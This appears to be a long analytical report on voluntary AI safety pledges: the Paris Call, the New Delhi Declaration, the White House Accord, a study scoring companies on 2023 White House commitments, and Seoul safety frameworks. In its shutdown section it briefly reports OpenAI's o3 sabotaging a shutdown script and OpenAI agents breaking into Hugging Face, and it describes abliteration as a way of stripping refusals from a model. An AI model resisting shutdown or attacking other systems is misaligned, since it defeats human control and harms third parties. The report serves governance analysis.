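| Subject of the clause | Who | Verb | What an outsider could check after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common framework for evaluation and risk management | Policy makers, researchers, developers | "are committed to establishing" | Whether the framework exists |
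| Publishing evaluation findings, shared repository | All signatories | "agree" | Whether the repository is online, and who has contributed |
| Meeting national safety standards, with independent evaluation | All signatories | "commit" | Compliance, but only where an authority has set or recognised standards |
| Legal responsibility for large-scale damage | Policy makers | "recognize" | Nothing |
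| Disclosing capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | "commit" | Whether each new model comes with a published account |
| Evaluation by qualified outsiders | Developers | "commit", with qualifiers | Very little, since a refusal may count as appropriate |
| Shutdown mechanisms | Developers | "commit" | Nothing, unless the company demonstrates them |
| Removal of safeguards from models | Developers | "acknowledge" | Nothing |
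| Internal risk management and protection of researchers | Developers | "recognize" | Nothing |
| Governance structure with independent oversight | Developers | "are committed to working on" | Whether a company has published one |
| Classifying and sharing serious incidents | All signatories | "recognize the value" | Nothing, because nobody has to start |
| Channels for whistleblowers | Policy makers | "commit" | Whether each government has opened one |

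CeSIA counted the word "voluntary" 15 times in the New Delhi Declaration. The word does not appear in the Paris Call, but the Call is no more binding, so counting it is a poor test on its own. The Call also contains no risk thresholds, although its drafters cited the Seoul commitments, which required companies to set them. It contains no red lines either, and it came out seven weeks before the date by which CeSIA and its partners had wanted governments to agree on some.

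The declaration also contains no deadline. The only date in its body is that of a United Nations Security Council meeting in September, which had already happened. The signatories wrote that "tangible and immediate results" were urgent but did not say when they would produce any. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the Élysée's communiqué did not specify a timetable or sanctions either.

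### The shutdown pledge

The most valuable promise in the Call is probably developers' commitment to "fail-safe mechanisms" that can stop their models, "including during training and internal use". Many rules on AI apply mainly once a product is on sale, but a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Both companies have signed the Call.

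One of the pledge's gaps is that it commits developers to having the mechanism but sets no threshold that would require them to use it. A company could build an excellent switch, watch an agent attack another firm's servers, and let the agent run for another hour to learn more without breaking the pledge.

The signatories' pledge covers only operations "within their control". Some of them, including Mistral AI, publish the weights of their models, which anyone can download. Mistral can turn off its own servers but not the copies on other people's computers. Developers acknowledge the risk of abliteration, a technique that finds and removes the part of a model that makes it refuse harmful requests, but they don't promise to do anything about it.

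In engineering, a fail-safe system becomes safe by itself when something goes wrong, which is a stricter requirement than having an off switch. On many trains, air pressure holds the brakes off, so a burst hose stops the train. The equivalent for AI agents would be for them to stop unless a monitor keeps sending them permission to continue. A shutdown button is useful but isn't fail-safe, because somebody has to notice the need for it, find it and press it. The Call doesn't define "fail-safe", and its bracketed examples ("restrictions, pauses or shutdowns") allow a company to count as fail-safe a limit on what the model can do.

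A shutdown mechanism may also fail because the model interferes with it. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American non-profit, found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged a script meant to turn it off, even when the researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. The experiment was artificial and the model is now old, but the result is a good reason to test shutdown mechanisms with the model running.

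A checkable version would need only a few more lines. For example, each developer could promise to be able to stop every running copy of a model on its own computers within fifteen minutes, to rehearse this twice a year in front of an outside observer, and to publish how long it took. The fifteen-minute limit is only an illustration, and engineers may prefer another number. Developers could agree on one without revealing anything about how their models work.

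### Outside evaluation and the shared repository

Developers commit to support the evaluation of their models by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The reference to existing practices weakens the promise more than "where appropriate" does, because a developer that already gives evaluators two weeks with a finished model can continue to do so, and one that gives evaluators no access can say that this is its existing practice.

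Some qualifier is sensible because good evaluators are scarce, and examining every minor update of a small model would waste their time. The EU's Code of Practice deals with this by listing the cases in which a company may go without outside evaluators. Under the Call, however, the developer decides what is appropriate and doesn't have to explain a refusal.

The earlier clause on strict compliance with national safety standards is much firmer. It calls for "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation" without the qualifier "where appropriate", though only where such standards exist. When a general clause conflicts with a more specific one, lawyers usually follow the specific one, so a company that wanted to refuse an evaluator would cite the clause about developers.

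President Macron made the promise sound stronger when he announced it. In the post reproduced in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026), he said everyone had committed to better "independent, public assessment" of the risks of the most advanced models. The English translation makes the promise sound slightly stronger still. Macron wrote that the signatories would *responsabiliser* the developers, which means getting them to take responsibility. NDTV's English text has "holding those who develop models accountable", which suggests that someone will hold them to account.

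The clause on the shared repository would be the easiest for a watchdog to follow up. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. In November 2027, anyone will be able to check whether the repository is online and, if it is, which signatories have added to it.

A standard format would be useful. METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol differed only because they treated cheating differently. If every evaluator used one rule, or reported all three results, officials could at least compare models. The text does not settle who will write the format, host the repository or pay for it. The listed contents (red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments, stress-test results) are only possibilities, introduced by the word "could". Each signatory also seems free to decide which of its own findings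 are sensitive, and a company is likely to apply that label more readily to embarrassing results than to good ones. A fairer rule would let a developer withhold the details of a dangerous finding but require it to list the test and disclose that it had withheld something.

The repository would need to keep some test material private to stay useful. When a benchmark is public, its questions and answers can end up in the next model's training data, and that model then scores well without being any more capable.

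### Incidents and whistleblowers

The gap between the text and accounts of it is widest on incident reporting. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), which drew on the Élysée's communiqué, reported that the signatories had committed to strengthening early warning and the notification of serious incidents. In the Call itself, they are "committed to" information sharing in general but only "recognize the value" of specific steps such as agreeing on how to classify incidents, sharing information quickly, and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The newspaper made a similar change on liability, reporting that policy makers had committed to clarify responsibilities for large-scale damage when they had only recognized the need to do so.

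The clause's subject matter is well chosen. It covers "AI control incidents", cyberattacks and warning signs that come before serious harm. The aviation industry learned a great deal from near misses, but AI companies have no comparable habit of telling each other about theirs.

Incidents are reported quickly only if people know beforehand what to report, to whom and by when. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a company that signs must send a first report within two days if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health. Officials can tell when a company misses these deadlines. The Call's signatories could have adopted the same deadlines, since several of them already operate under the Code.

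The whistleblower clause has a strong verb and a named actor. Policy makers commit to offer secure and confidential channels through which employees and others can raise concerns about systemic risks, without fear of legal or professional retaliation. A ministry can open a channel with little more than an encrypted form and somebody discreet to read the messages, but removing the fear of retaliation takes legislation, because employers decide whom to fire.

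How much the clause adds depends on the country. Finland, France and the Netherlands must already protect whistleblowers under EU law, which since August 2026 has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act. Canada's federal whistleblower law covers public servants, so an employee of a private developer such as Cohere would have to rely mainly on a section of the Criminal Code that bars employers from punishing people who report offences to law enforcement, and building a risky model isn't an offence. Canada is a good place to check in a year whether the promise has changed anything.

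Most of the people who could blow the whistle on OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft work in the United States, whose government hasn't signed. The companies could have filled that gap by promising not to use confidentiality agreements against employees who report serious risks, but they only recognized the importance of internal reporting lines that protect researchers.

### The case for the Call, and who signed it

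The French presidency's main argument, as ABC Color reported it, is that the Call is the first declaration to bring together companies' commitments to an international, coordinated response to the risks of the most advanced models. This is right only in a narrow sense, because sixteen companies from several continents had already made safety commitments at Seoul in 2024, though in a text of their own. In Paris, companies and governments signed the same document, which has some value because each side can hold the other to its promises. For example, if the governments open whistleblower channels but the developers don't set up the repository, the governments will have a reason to complain, and vice versa.

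Macron also presented the Call as part of a longer effort. According to ABC Color's *Macron pide prohibir "ciertos usos" de la IA que pongan en riesgo* (2026), he told the newspaper Les Echos that France would promote European regulation and try to extend "these commitments" to the United States, Canada and other countries. Canada had just signed the Call, so he was probably referring at least partly to a separate charter on children. Still, a government that wants legislation can reasonably start with a text that companies will sign.

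CeSIA judged that the Call lacks teeth, and Stanciuc summarised it as containing no shared risk limits. After New Delhi, CeSIA had demanded common red lines and a way to verify them, which explains its dissatisfaction. By that standard, the Call is better than its predecessor on verification, since the signatories at least mention independent evaluators and a public repository, but no better on red lines. The signatories also went ahead without the United States, as CeSIA had asked.

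Counting the signatories takes some judgement because the published lists differ. The nine states on the Dutch page are France and the eight countries whose leaders the Élysée named as taking part in the meeting, so the page may have been copied from the list of participants. The Canadian government, ABC Color and Stanciuc give six: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway.

The other governments' statements fit the shorter list. Libnanews reported that Finland's president confirmed his country's support for the declaration. Downing Street confirmed that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had taken part. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, discussed technical cooperation and stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Six states and ten companies is therefore the safer count. Anyone who wants to hold Britain, Japan or Sierra Leone to the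 Call should first ask their governments whether they signed.

### The New Delhi Declaration

The Indian hosts organised the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 around seven "chakras", or pillars, such as democratising AI resources and safe and trustworthy AI. CeSIA complained that the drafters had carefully described the initiatives under each pillar as voluntary and without legal force. "Voluntary" was the most frequent word in the text after "AI".

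The declaration fails nearly all of the tests, though it easily passes the one on who signed. Its closest thing to a specific action is under the pillar on trustworthy AI, where the signatories welcomed a shared collection of technical tools and good practice, somewhat like the Paris repository. But nobody has to contribute to the collection, and the declaration includes no threshold, outside verification or penalty.

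Amba Kak of AI Now dismissed the declaration as another round of generic voluntary promises. Stuart Russell told the news agency AFP that the commitments had some value and that countries should build on them to create legally binding ones. Both want binding rules, but they disagree about whether a voluntary text is a step towards such rules or a substitute for them.

Russell's argument is a good one for voluntary texts in general but a rather poor one for this declaration. California's SB 53 turned the Seoul companies' promise to publish safety frameworks into a legal duty, so a voluntary text can become law within a year and a half. But the Seoul companies had promised something a legislator could copy into a bill, and it is hard to see which sentence of the New Delhi Declaration a parliament could use in the same way.

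CeSIA partly blamed the Trump administration. Speaking for the administration, Michael Kratsios repeated that it "totally" rejected global governance of AI. But in the same few days, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all publicly supported some international oversight, and Dario Amodei even suggested an enforceable treaty that China would sign. CeSIA took this as evidence that industry and scientists agree on a binding framework. That reading is too generous, because a chief executive can safely support a treaty that his own government has ruled out.

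CeSIA also pointed to Switzerland, which will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027 and has said it wants to return to governance. Britain plans to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency the same year, Libnanews reported. Either meeting could review the Paris Call, but the signatories did not arrange for a review.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence commits to more specific actions than either text. Its six companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, each of which a company either has or doesn't have. Each company is responsible for its own, so it is also clear who must act. The six include Google, Meta and xAI, which are missing from the Paris Call.

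The Accord's design resembles the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the 2001 collapse of Enron, whose auditor had approved its published accounts. The act made executives responsible for internal controls and put a board committee in charge of the external auditor. It also created a public body to inspect auditors and made it a crime for an executive to knowingly certify false accounts. The Accord includes the parts that apply within companies, but not the public inspector or the criminal penalties.

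AI auditors also lack the kind of detailed standards that financial auditors had long before Enron. AI companies have not agreed on a common testing method. Suppose one company's auditor checks whether it followed its own safety framework, while another's tests the models directly. Both could report that all is well, but the reports would mean different things. The public learns very little about risk from a finding that a company followed a weak policy perfectly.

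The Accord has no published risk threshold and no legal penalty. Follow-up depends on the oversight committee that President Trump described without naming its members. A different administration may not want to continue it, which is one reason the signatories' remark about eventually putting the steps into law matters.

### What rights organisations ask

The eight tests come mostly from people worried about very capable models. Rights organisations ask how a declaration deals with discrimination, surveillance and remedies, the same issues Amnesty International raises about AI systems. They also ask whether the people affected had a say in the text and whether it covers military use of AI.

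The last question dates from the first summit, at Bletchley. In October 2023 more than a hundred British and international organisations and individuals, including trade unions and Amnesty International, signed an open letter complaining that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. The Bletchley Declaration nevertheless mentioned human rights, fairness, privacy and the reduction of bias, none of which appear in the Paris Call. The Call's liability clause covers only "large-scale damages", so it does nothing for someone who loses a job or a benefit because of a faulty system.

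The Dutch government, which signed the Call, has itself caused this kind of harm. Its tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and demanded large repayments, which ruined some of them. In a 2021 report, Amnesty showed that the authority's risk-scoring algorithm had treated foreign nationality as a reason for suspicion. Because that system was far from the frontier of AI, a safety organisation could give full marks to a declaration that would not have helped those families.

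Safety groups can reply that a short text about one danger shouldn't have to cover every other, and that governments have data protection and equality law for the rest. That is fair for a text that is openly about frontier models. But the safety tests should also include the question about remedies, because patients will want to know whom they can sue if an AI system shuts down a hospital network.

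Governments can make firmer promises when the people at risk are easy to picture. On the day of the Paris meeting, Macron announced that OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies would submit their models to independent evaluation and prior audits before making them available to minors, ABC Color reported. He also said that AI uses that endanger children should be banned. Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026) dated the charter's adoption to the following day, at the Paris Peace Forum. CeSIA and METR would also like audits before release for dangerous capabilities, without the qualifier "where appropriate". The companies evidently think pre-release audits are workable.

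### Do the tests undervalue principles?

Diplomats can object that this misses the point of a declaration. States that disagree about almost everything need common words before they can negotiate rules, and a statement of principles will always score low on a checklist designed for contracts. Some precedents support this objection. The EU's AI Act defines an AI system in nearly the same words as the OECD, whose AI principles are not binding. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was not legally binding when it was adopted in 1948, but governments later turned it into two binding treaties.

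Those treaties took 18 years to write and another ten to enter into force. AI companies release new models every few months, so even a tenth of that delay would be long.

Shortly before the 2025 Paris summit, the French foreign-policy institute Ifri (2025) made a related argument for an AI governance framework that was adaptable, flexible and "future-proof". A numerical threshold written into a declaration might be obsolete within a year, whereas a principle would still apply. But a declaration can still be precise about procedure. Its signatories could promise, for instance, that a named body will publish thresholds by a certain month and revise them every year.

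It is fairer to judge a statement of principles by whether it settles anything that was in dispute. The Bletchley Declaration did, because governments that had never discussed catastrophic risk from AI together, including those of the United States and China, agreed that it deserved attention. They also started the International AI Safety Report, which continued the work after the summit. Repeating the same principles at a fourth summit adds much less. The Paris Call does better on this test than on the others. Ten companies accepted that outsiders should hear about failures of control, which companies dislike admitting, and that their responsibility to be able to stop a model begins during training.

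The principle governments most obviously still dispute is whether AI should have international rules at all. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris meeting, but his government did not sign even a text that commits states to very little. An American signature under a bare statement that frontier models need common rules would have had no safety content, but it would have been a bigger change than most of the clauses in the Call.

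## Did companies keep the promises they made to the White House?

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on how well they had kept their promises to the Biden administration. They describe this as the first comprehensive check. The companies scored 53% on average, with OpenAI highest at 83.3% and Apple lowest at 13.3%.

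Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani wrote the paper as university researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, doing the work of a company watchdog. They scored the companies with a rubric, a list of questions with fixed point values applied to every company in the same way.

### The eight promises

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the promises in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple joined in July 2024.

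The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the promises. The table summarises them, with the number of questions Wang and colleagues derived from each and the average score.

| Promise | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own models to find their weaknesses) | 3 | 35% |
| Sharing information about risks with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
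| Protecting unreleased model weights from theft | 3 | 23% (17% in the abstract) |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on what models can and can't do | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Using AI on problems such as cancer and climate change | 3 | 35% |

The Biden administration called the promises "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Paul Scharre of the Washington think tank CNAS agreed in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies said they intended to keep the promises until regulations covered substantially the same issues, but the White House set up no system to monitor compliance in the meantime.

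### From promises to 30 questions

The White House never specified what a company had to do to fulfil a promise, so Wang and colleagues turned each of 30 phrases from the promises into a yes-or-no question. A company's score is the share of questions answered yes.

They wrote detailed criteria for each question and refined them as they found disagreements. The scores depend heavily on these criteria. To get the point for outside red-teaming, for example, a company had to describe a structured exercise and what the outsiders did. IBM had hired another firm to attack its Granite model but did not explain how the work was done, so it got no point. Cohere, Scale AI and Stability AI each got the point for taking part in a public red-teaming challenge. The raters could defend each decision, but it is hard to believe that IBM's model had less outside testing than Cohere's.

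Wang and colleagues seem to have scored one promise incorrectly. Companies promised to set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who report flaws, "or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". Wang and colleagues split this into two questions worth a point each. Google, Amazon, Adobe and Meta had added AI to an existing programme, and Inflection had started a new one, so all five scored 50% even though they had kept the promise. If a single question accepted either action, the average for this promise would rise from 34% to 50%, and Google would draw level with Anthropic at 23 points out of 29.

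### What counted as evidence

Wang and colleagues used only information the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. They excluded leaks, press reports and other people's analysis because they thought it fairer for companies to control what their scores depended on.

The researchers started with each company's main documents, such as technical reports, usage policies and safety frameworks. They then used a script to ask Perplexity, an AI search engine, each question about each company, and checked the pages it linked to. They read hundreds of documents but admit that they probably missed some, since companies take pages down or bury them several layers deep in their websites.

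Where a question concerned a particular model, Wang and colleagues scored the company's flagship. For Google they chose Gemini 1.0, although Google had released Gemini 1.5 earlier in 2024, and for Microsoft they chose Phi-4, a small model. Google and Microsoft could reasonably have objected to these choices, but Wang and colleagues describe no stage at which companies could see their scores or reply to them. Giving companies a week to point out errors, without power to block publication, would have been worth the trouble.

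Two authors separately scored all 480 combinations, giving a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%. All four authors then discussed the other 117 until they settled on a score for each.

Wang and colleagues describe 75.6% as substantial agreement. That is generous, because two people who answered yes or no by tossing coins would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa is a standard way of allowing for this. If both raters said yes about half the time, as in the final scores, it comes to

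(0.756 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.51

which statisticians usually call moderate. The raters initially disagreed on about seven questions per company, and each question is worth 3.3 percentage points. A gap of one or two questions between companies therefore means very little, though the gap between OpenAI and Apple is far too large to explain this way.

### One promise worked through

The seventh promise is a good test of the method because it is so vague. In it, companies "commit generally" to give their trust and safety teams more power, contribute to research on AI safety, improve privacy, protect children and manage AI's risks. Wang and colleagues derived four questions from it, and scored OpenAI as follows:

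- Does the company empower its trust and safety team? No. OpenAI had set up a Safety and Security Committee, but the raters found no relevant mention of a trust and safety team.
- Does it advance AI safety research? Yes, because of its Preparedness Framework, which is OpenAI's safety framework.
- Does it advance privacy? Yes, because it explains how it limits the use of personal information.
- Does it protect children? Yes, because it works with two organisations that fight child sexual abuse material.

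OpenAI therefore scored 3 out of 4, or 75%. Across all eight promises, it scored 25 out of 30, or 83.3%, which put it first.

A slightly more lenient rater could have accepted the Safety and Security Committee, since the White House never defined a trust and safety team. OpenAI would then have scored 100% on this promise and 86.7% overall. A stricter one could have argued that a safety framework is a policy rather than research. OpenAI would then have got 50% here and 80% overall, level with Anthropic. (OpenAI does publish safety research, so it deserved the point, but the raters cited weak evidence for it.)

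The score also depends on how much weight each question gets. If the question about the safety team counted double, on the grounds that the other three are easy to satisfy, OpenAI would have 3 points out of 5, or 60%.

The choice of questions can also lower a company's score. The promise's full title includes research on "avoiding harmful bias and discrimination", but none of the four questions covers it. Adobe had published research on fairness in AI but received no credit because the raters did not regard it as safety research. With a fifth question on bias, Adobe would have scored 2 out of 5 instead of 1 out of 4.

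Every question has the same weight, so a promise with more questions counts for more. Public reporting makes up 7 of the 30 points and rewards for reporting flaws only 2, though the White House did not rank one above the other. If each promise counted equally, OpenAI's score would rise to 85%, the average company's would fall from 53% to 49%, and Microsoft would overtake Google, but the broad picture would stay the same.

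### The scores

| Company | Joined | Points out of 30 | Score | Points for protecting weights (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 25 | 83.3% | 2 |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 24 | 80.0% | 2 |
| Google | July 2023 | 23 | 76.7% | 1 |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 22 | 73.3% | 2 |
| Amazon | July 2023 | 20 | 66.7% | 1 |
| Meta | July 2023 | 20 | 66.7% | 0 |
| IBM | September 2023 | 16 | 53.3% | 0 |
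| Nvidia | September 2023 | 15 | 50.0% | 0 |
| Salesforce | September 2023 | 15 | 50.0% | 0 |
| Palantir | September 2023 | 14 | 46.7% | 3, by default |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 13 | 43.3% | 0 |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | 12 | 40.0% | 0 |
| Adobe | September 2023 | 11 | 36.7% | 0 |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 11 | 36.7% | 0 |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | 11 | 36.7% | 0 |
| Apple | July 2024 | 4 | 13.3% | 0 |

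Wang and colleagues put most emphasis on the companies' poor result on protecting model weights. Their abstract gives an average of 17% and says that 11 companies scored zero, while their results section gives 22.9%, which is still poor. The difference comes from Palantir. The raters described it as not being a frontier developer and gave it all three points by default, but the list of companies with zero includes it. Without those points the companies have 8 out of 48 (17%), and with them 11 out of 48 (22.9%). The table above includes the points, so it shows only ten zeros.

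Wang and colleagues also give Palantir and Scale AI 36.7% each in the text, which is lower than in their table of results. Their published reasons for Scale AI's score support the lower figure.

Default points also help explain why companies scored so well on marking AI-generated sound and images. Eight of the 16 had flagship products that produced neither, so they automatically got all four points. The other eight still averaged about 84%, and only Apple scored zero. Palantir gained the most from default points, which supplied half of its 14 points. If questions that do not apply to a company were left out instead, Palantir's score would fall to 30% and the average company's to just under 50%.

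All 16 companies met the criterion for reporting what their models can do, which also helps them promote those models. None met the criterion for helping citizens understand AI, for which the raters required a lasting programme covering the technology's nature, capabilities, limitations and impact.

### When each company joined

The companies that joined in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and those that joined in September averaged 44.6%. The first group had two more months to publish evidence, but both groups had over 15 months by the end of 2024. Wang and colleagues therefore think the likelier explanation is that the promises fit the first group's business better.

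The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places, averaging 74.4% against 40.7% for the rest. All six were among the seven companies that made the commitments in July 2023. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%, below the average for companies that joined in September. This suggests that being a large frontier developer mattered more than joining early. Forum membership itself also earned two of the 30 points, because the raters accepted it as evidence of sharing information with other companies.

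Apple is the hardest to compare because it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Its score of 13.3% may be low because it had barely started carrying out the commitments. Scoring each company a year after it joined would have been fairer, but it would have taken longer and meant comparing models from different years.

The promises also changed between the first two rounds. In July, those about particular models covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and anything else then on the market. In September, the White House extended them to any model more powerful than the company's own best. Under the July wording, several promises would not have applied to a company that never surpassed GPT-4. Phi-4 may well not have been covered, in which case Microsoft lost points for things it had not promised to do.

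### Does silence mean a broken promise?

The rubric's main weakness is that it measures what companies disclose, and a company can keep a promise without telling anyone. IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce all scored zero on detecting insider threats, meaning employees who might steal model weights. According to the raters' notes, all three sell services that detect such threats, but had not made clear that they used them to protect their own models. The companies probably do use them this way.

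Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only the promise on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything, and that a company may have good reasons to keep quiet about its security or what it has told a government. They argue that it is still fair to judge the companies on what they disclose, because the promises were public and prominent and the companies had said they supported transparency. They add that companies could reveal more without harming themselves. For example, at least one company had satisfied each of the three questions on protecting model weights.

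This is a good argument for expecting more disclosure. Anthropic could say that it had a programme against insider threats without helping anybody steal a model. But a score of zero isn't evidence of a broken promise, so the fair reading of the 53% is that companies had given public evidence for about half of what the raters looked for.

Secrecy is most natural for two of the promises, protecting model weights and sharing information about risks. If every company had secretly kept both in full, the average score would rise from 53% to 67%. A third of the points would still be missing, mostly on subjects where companies have little reason to hide good behaviour.

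Public reporting is the best place to look for actual breaches, because a company that doesn't report has broken its promise. Companies averaged 64% in this area, and only Anthropic met the criteria for all seven questions. Some of the zeros are debatable, though. Microsoft published safety tests for Phi-4 but lost a point because they didn't cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The White House had asked companies to publish results on dangerous capabilities only where it was responsible to do so.

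The rubric can also make a company look better than it is. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they gave credit for good steps even when a company also acted against the same goal. Some of the evidence also predates the promises. Two of Meta's points rest on documents from 2022, and Salesforce's point on children rests on one from 2019. Those points show that a company was behaving well, but not that its promises to the White House changed what it did.

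The raters did not automatically accept companies' claims. Meta said that publishing material about its models fulfilled its promise to share information, but the raters wanted evidence that it had shared information that was not public.

Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories about their progress a year after they signed, and all but Inflection replied. Wang and colleagues report that she found progress on red-teaming and watermarking, and less on sharing information, rewarding outside reports and publishing. Their own results broadly agree with hers. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* also reported shortfalls, though several people told its reporter that the promises were a good first step. Asking a company that has disclosed little lets it explain itself, but also lets it describe its conduct in the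 most favourable terms. Only an auditor with access to internal records could establish whether a score of zero for protecting model weights means that a company has no protection.

### Three recommendations

Wang and colleagues recommend that governments word future commitments precisely, stating a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. The phrase "protect children" includes neither. More precise wording would have reduced disagreement among the raters, and a company could not dispute its score by offering its own definition.

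Their second recommendation is to match each commitment to the companies it suits. Palantir and Scale AI mostly build products for customers, so it made little sense to ask them to protect model weights in the same way as OpenAI. The raters scored this inconsistently, giving Palantir the points by default and Scale AI none. Wang and colleagues point to the 2024 White House commitments on sexual images made or shared without consent, which give Meta and Microsoft different duties because they run different platforms. However, a single rubric is harder to use when every company has promised something different.

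The third is that companies should have to show the public what they have done, for example in a report six months after signing that covers each promise. This is the most useful of the three because it would largely remove the excuse for silence. It would also help outsiders see whether a company had changed anything or was already doing what it promised. Wang and colleagues praise Anthropic for a web page that lists its commitments beside its actions, and think every major developer could do the same.

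### After the change of administration

President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. The companies' promises were separate from the order, and Wang and colleagues note in the conference version of their paper that they "were not undone". The promises had never been law, so there was nothing to repeal. Under their terms, they last until regulation covers the same issues, and Congress has not passed any that does.

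In March 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog that was monitoring Anthropic's transparency pages, noticed that the company had removed the Biden-era commitments from them, TechCrunch reported. Anthropic replied that it still stood by the commitments and would add a section showing how its work matched them.

In September 2026 the Trump administration obtained promises of its own in the White House Accord. Five of the six signatories, all except xAI, had also signed the 2023 commitments. The Accord's wording is more specific, roughly as Wang and colleagues had asked, but its signatories have not promised a public report by a fixed date, so outsiders may find it just as hard to score as the 2023 commitments.

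The 2025 scores describe companies as they were at the end of 2024, and some scores would change if the companies were rated again now. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because each had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to its models. Google DeepMind and Microsoft have since agreed to let NIST test their models before release. If each company earned the point for this and nothing else changed, Google's score would rise to 80% and Microsoft's to 76.7%. All 16 companies also got a point for belonging to the institute's consortium, and raters would have to decide how to treat it, since the government renamed and refocused the institute in 2025. Anyone can redo the scoring, because Wang and colleagues have published their search scripts, their sources and the reason for each of the 480 scores.

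## Did companies keep the promises they made at the Seoul summit?

The White House promises of 2023 had no deadline and very little wording that an outsider could test. The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024 accepted a stricter obligation, to publish a specific document by a set date. By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published one. The organisations that grade these documents give most of them low scores, and several of the higher-scoring companies have since weakened their most demanding promise.

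### What they signed

Each company promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and each company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

That last promise is remarkable for a voluntary text, because a company might have to abandon a model it had already paid to train. But each company sets the thresholds that trigger it, and nobody has to approve them. According to the copy in AGORA, companies should take advice on thresholds from "trusted actors", including their own governments "as appropriate", and explain how they chose them.

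Companies have used this freedom to define similar dangers in different ways. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 set one of its thresholds at a model that could "significantly help" someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon of mass destruction and use it. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons was "meaningful" help to a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Because of that date, a new model could cross OpenAI's threshold even if it helped a novice no more than a 2024 chatbot did. A developer that compared the same model with those already on the market would find no extra risk.

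Sixteen companies signed at Seoul. The American companies Magic and NVIDIA and the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax joined later. MLex (2025) noticed new Chinese names on the British government's list on 7 February 2025, three days before the frameworks were due. Three days is too little time to write a serious safety framework, so the companies that joined late deserved a little longer.

### Who published a framework

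The Seoul Commitment Tracker, which The Midas Project (2025) launched around the deadline, grades each signatory on how good its policy is on paper and, where there is evidence, in practice. Its creator advised people not to take the grades too seriously and called them one opinionated view, which is a fair description because the method relies more on judgement than on counting points.

On 19 February the Midas Project announced that most signatories, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had "failed to live up to every component of the promise". Their failures were very different. An early version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists the frameworks signatories have published, shows that Meta had a framework, xAI had a draft and Mistral had nothing. The watchdog also credited many companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with specifically addressing biological weapons,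 cyberattacks and deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims.

METR's list is simpler than the tracker and better for counting. An early version had 11 frameworks. NVIDIA's brought the total to 12 by March 2025, and METR still counted 12 that December. Six signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research body in Abu Dhabi. METR did not count IBM's summary of its existing practices or Samsung's framework for AI on its own devices as frameworks for severe risks.

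There was little sign of progress in 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June, reports that Mistral and Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, still had no published framework. It does not cover the other four. Twelve is therefore the safest figure for late 2026, though one of the smaller companies may have published a framework since.

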